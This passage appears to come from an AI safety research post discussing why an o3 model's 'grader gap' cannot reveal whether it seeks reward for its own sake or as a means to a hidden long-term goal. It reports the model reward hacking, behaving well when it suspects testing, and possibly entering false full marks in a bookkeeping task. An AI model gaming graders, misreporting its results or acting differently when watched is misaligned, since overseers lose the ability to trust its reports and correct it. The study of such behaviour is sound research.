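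### Why the motive stays unclear

The grader gap can't distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else. Both do what they believe the grader rewards while a grader is present, so both have a large gap.

In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the experimenters thinks the right conclusion about o3 is "we can't tell what it is". People commonly assumed that the model only wanted reward on the task in front of it, which made it seem less worrying than a model with longer-term plans. Researchers would normally use honesty tests to find out, but almost any question about reward set off very long reasoning about what the test was really for, including guesses about what the testers wanted the model to think they wanted. This reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

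Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the number test is itself a kind of honesty test. A model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to ignore the user so openly, because developers can easily train that behaviour away and might change the model's goal by doing so. A model that follows the note anyway therefore probably cares only about the immediate reward.

The reply was that this objection assumes the model expects openness to hurt it. Before safety training, nothing had penalised the model for looking misaligned, and pursuing reward directly had worked well. It might also correctly judge that misbehaviour in a toy test wouldn't delay its release or lead to heavy retraining. A model with a long-term goal could then seek reward out of habit, without thinking about the goal each time. The objection is still partly right, since a careful schemer has little to gain from an odd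 number in a toy test, but it applies less to a model that reasons as confusedly as this one did.

Another reader asked why the released o3 followed the note less often than the late version. Safety training is the likely reason, though it may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it. The commenter who defended the cautious reading thinks the tendency was "definitely not completely undone", because the released o3 still hacks in ordinary use and sometimes behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

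The two motives could lead to different behaviour in the bookkeeping task if nobody would ever read the mark and it had no effect on training. A model that values reward for its own sake might still enter full marks if it counts the mark as reward, whereas a model that uses reward to protect another goal would gain nothing from full marks and might well enter an honest mark.
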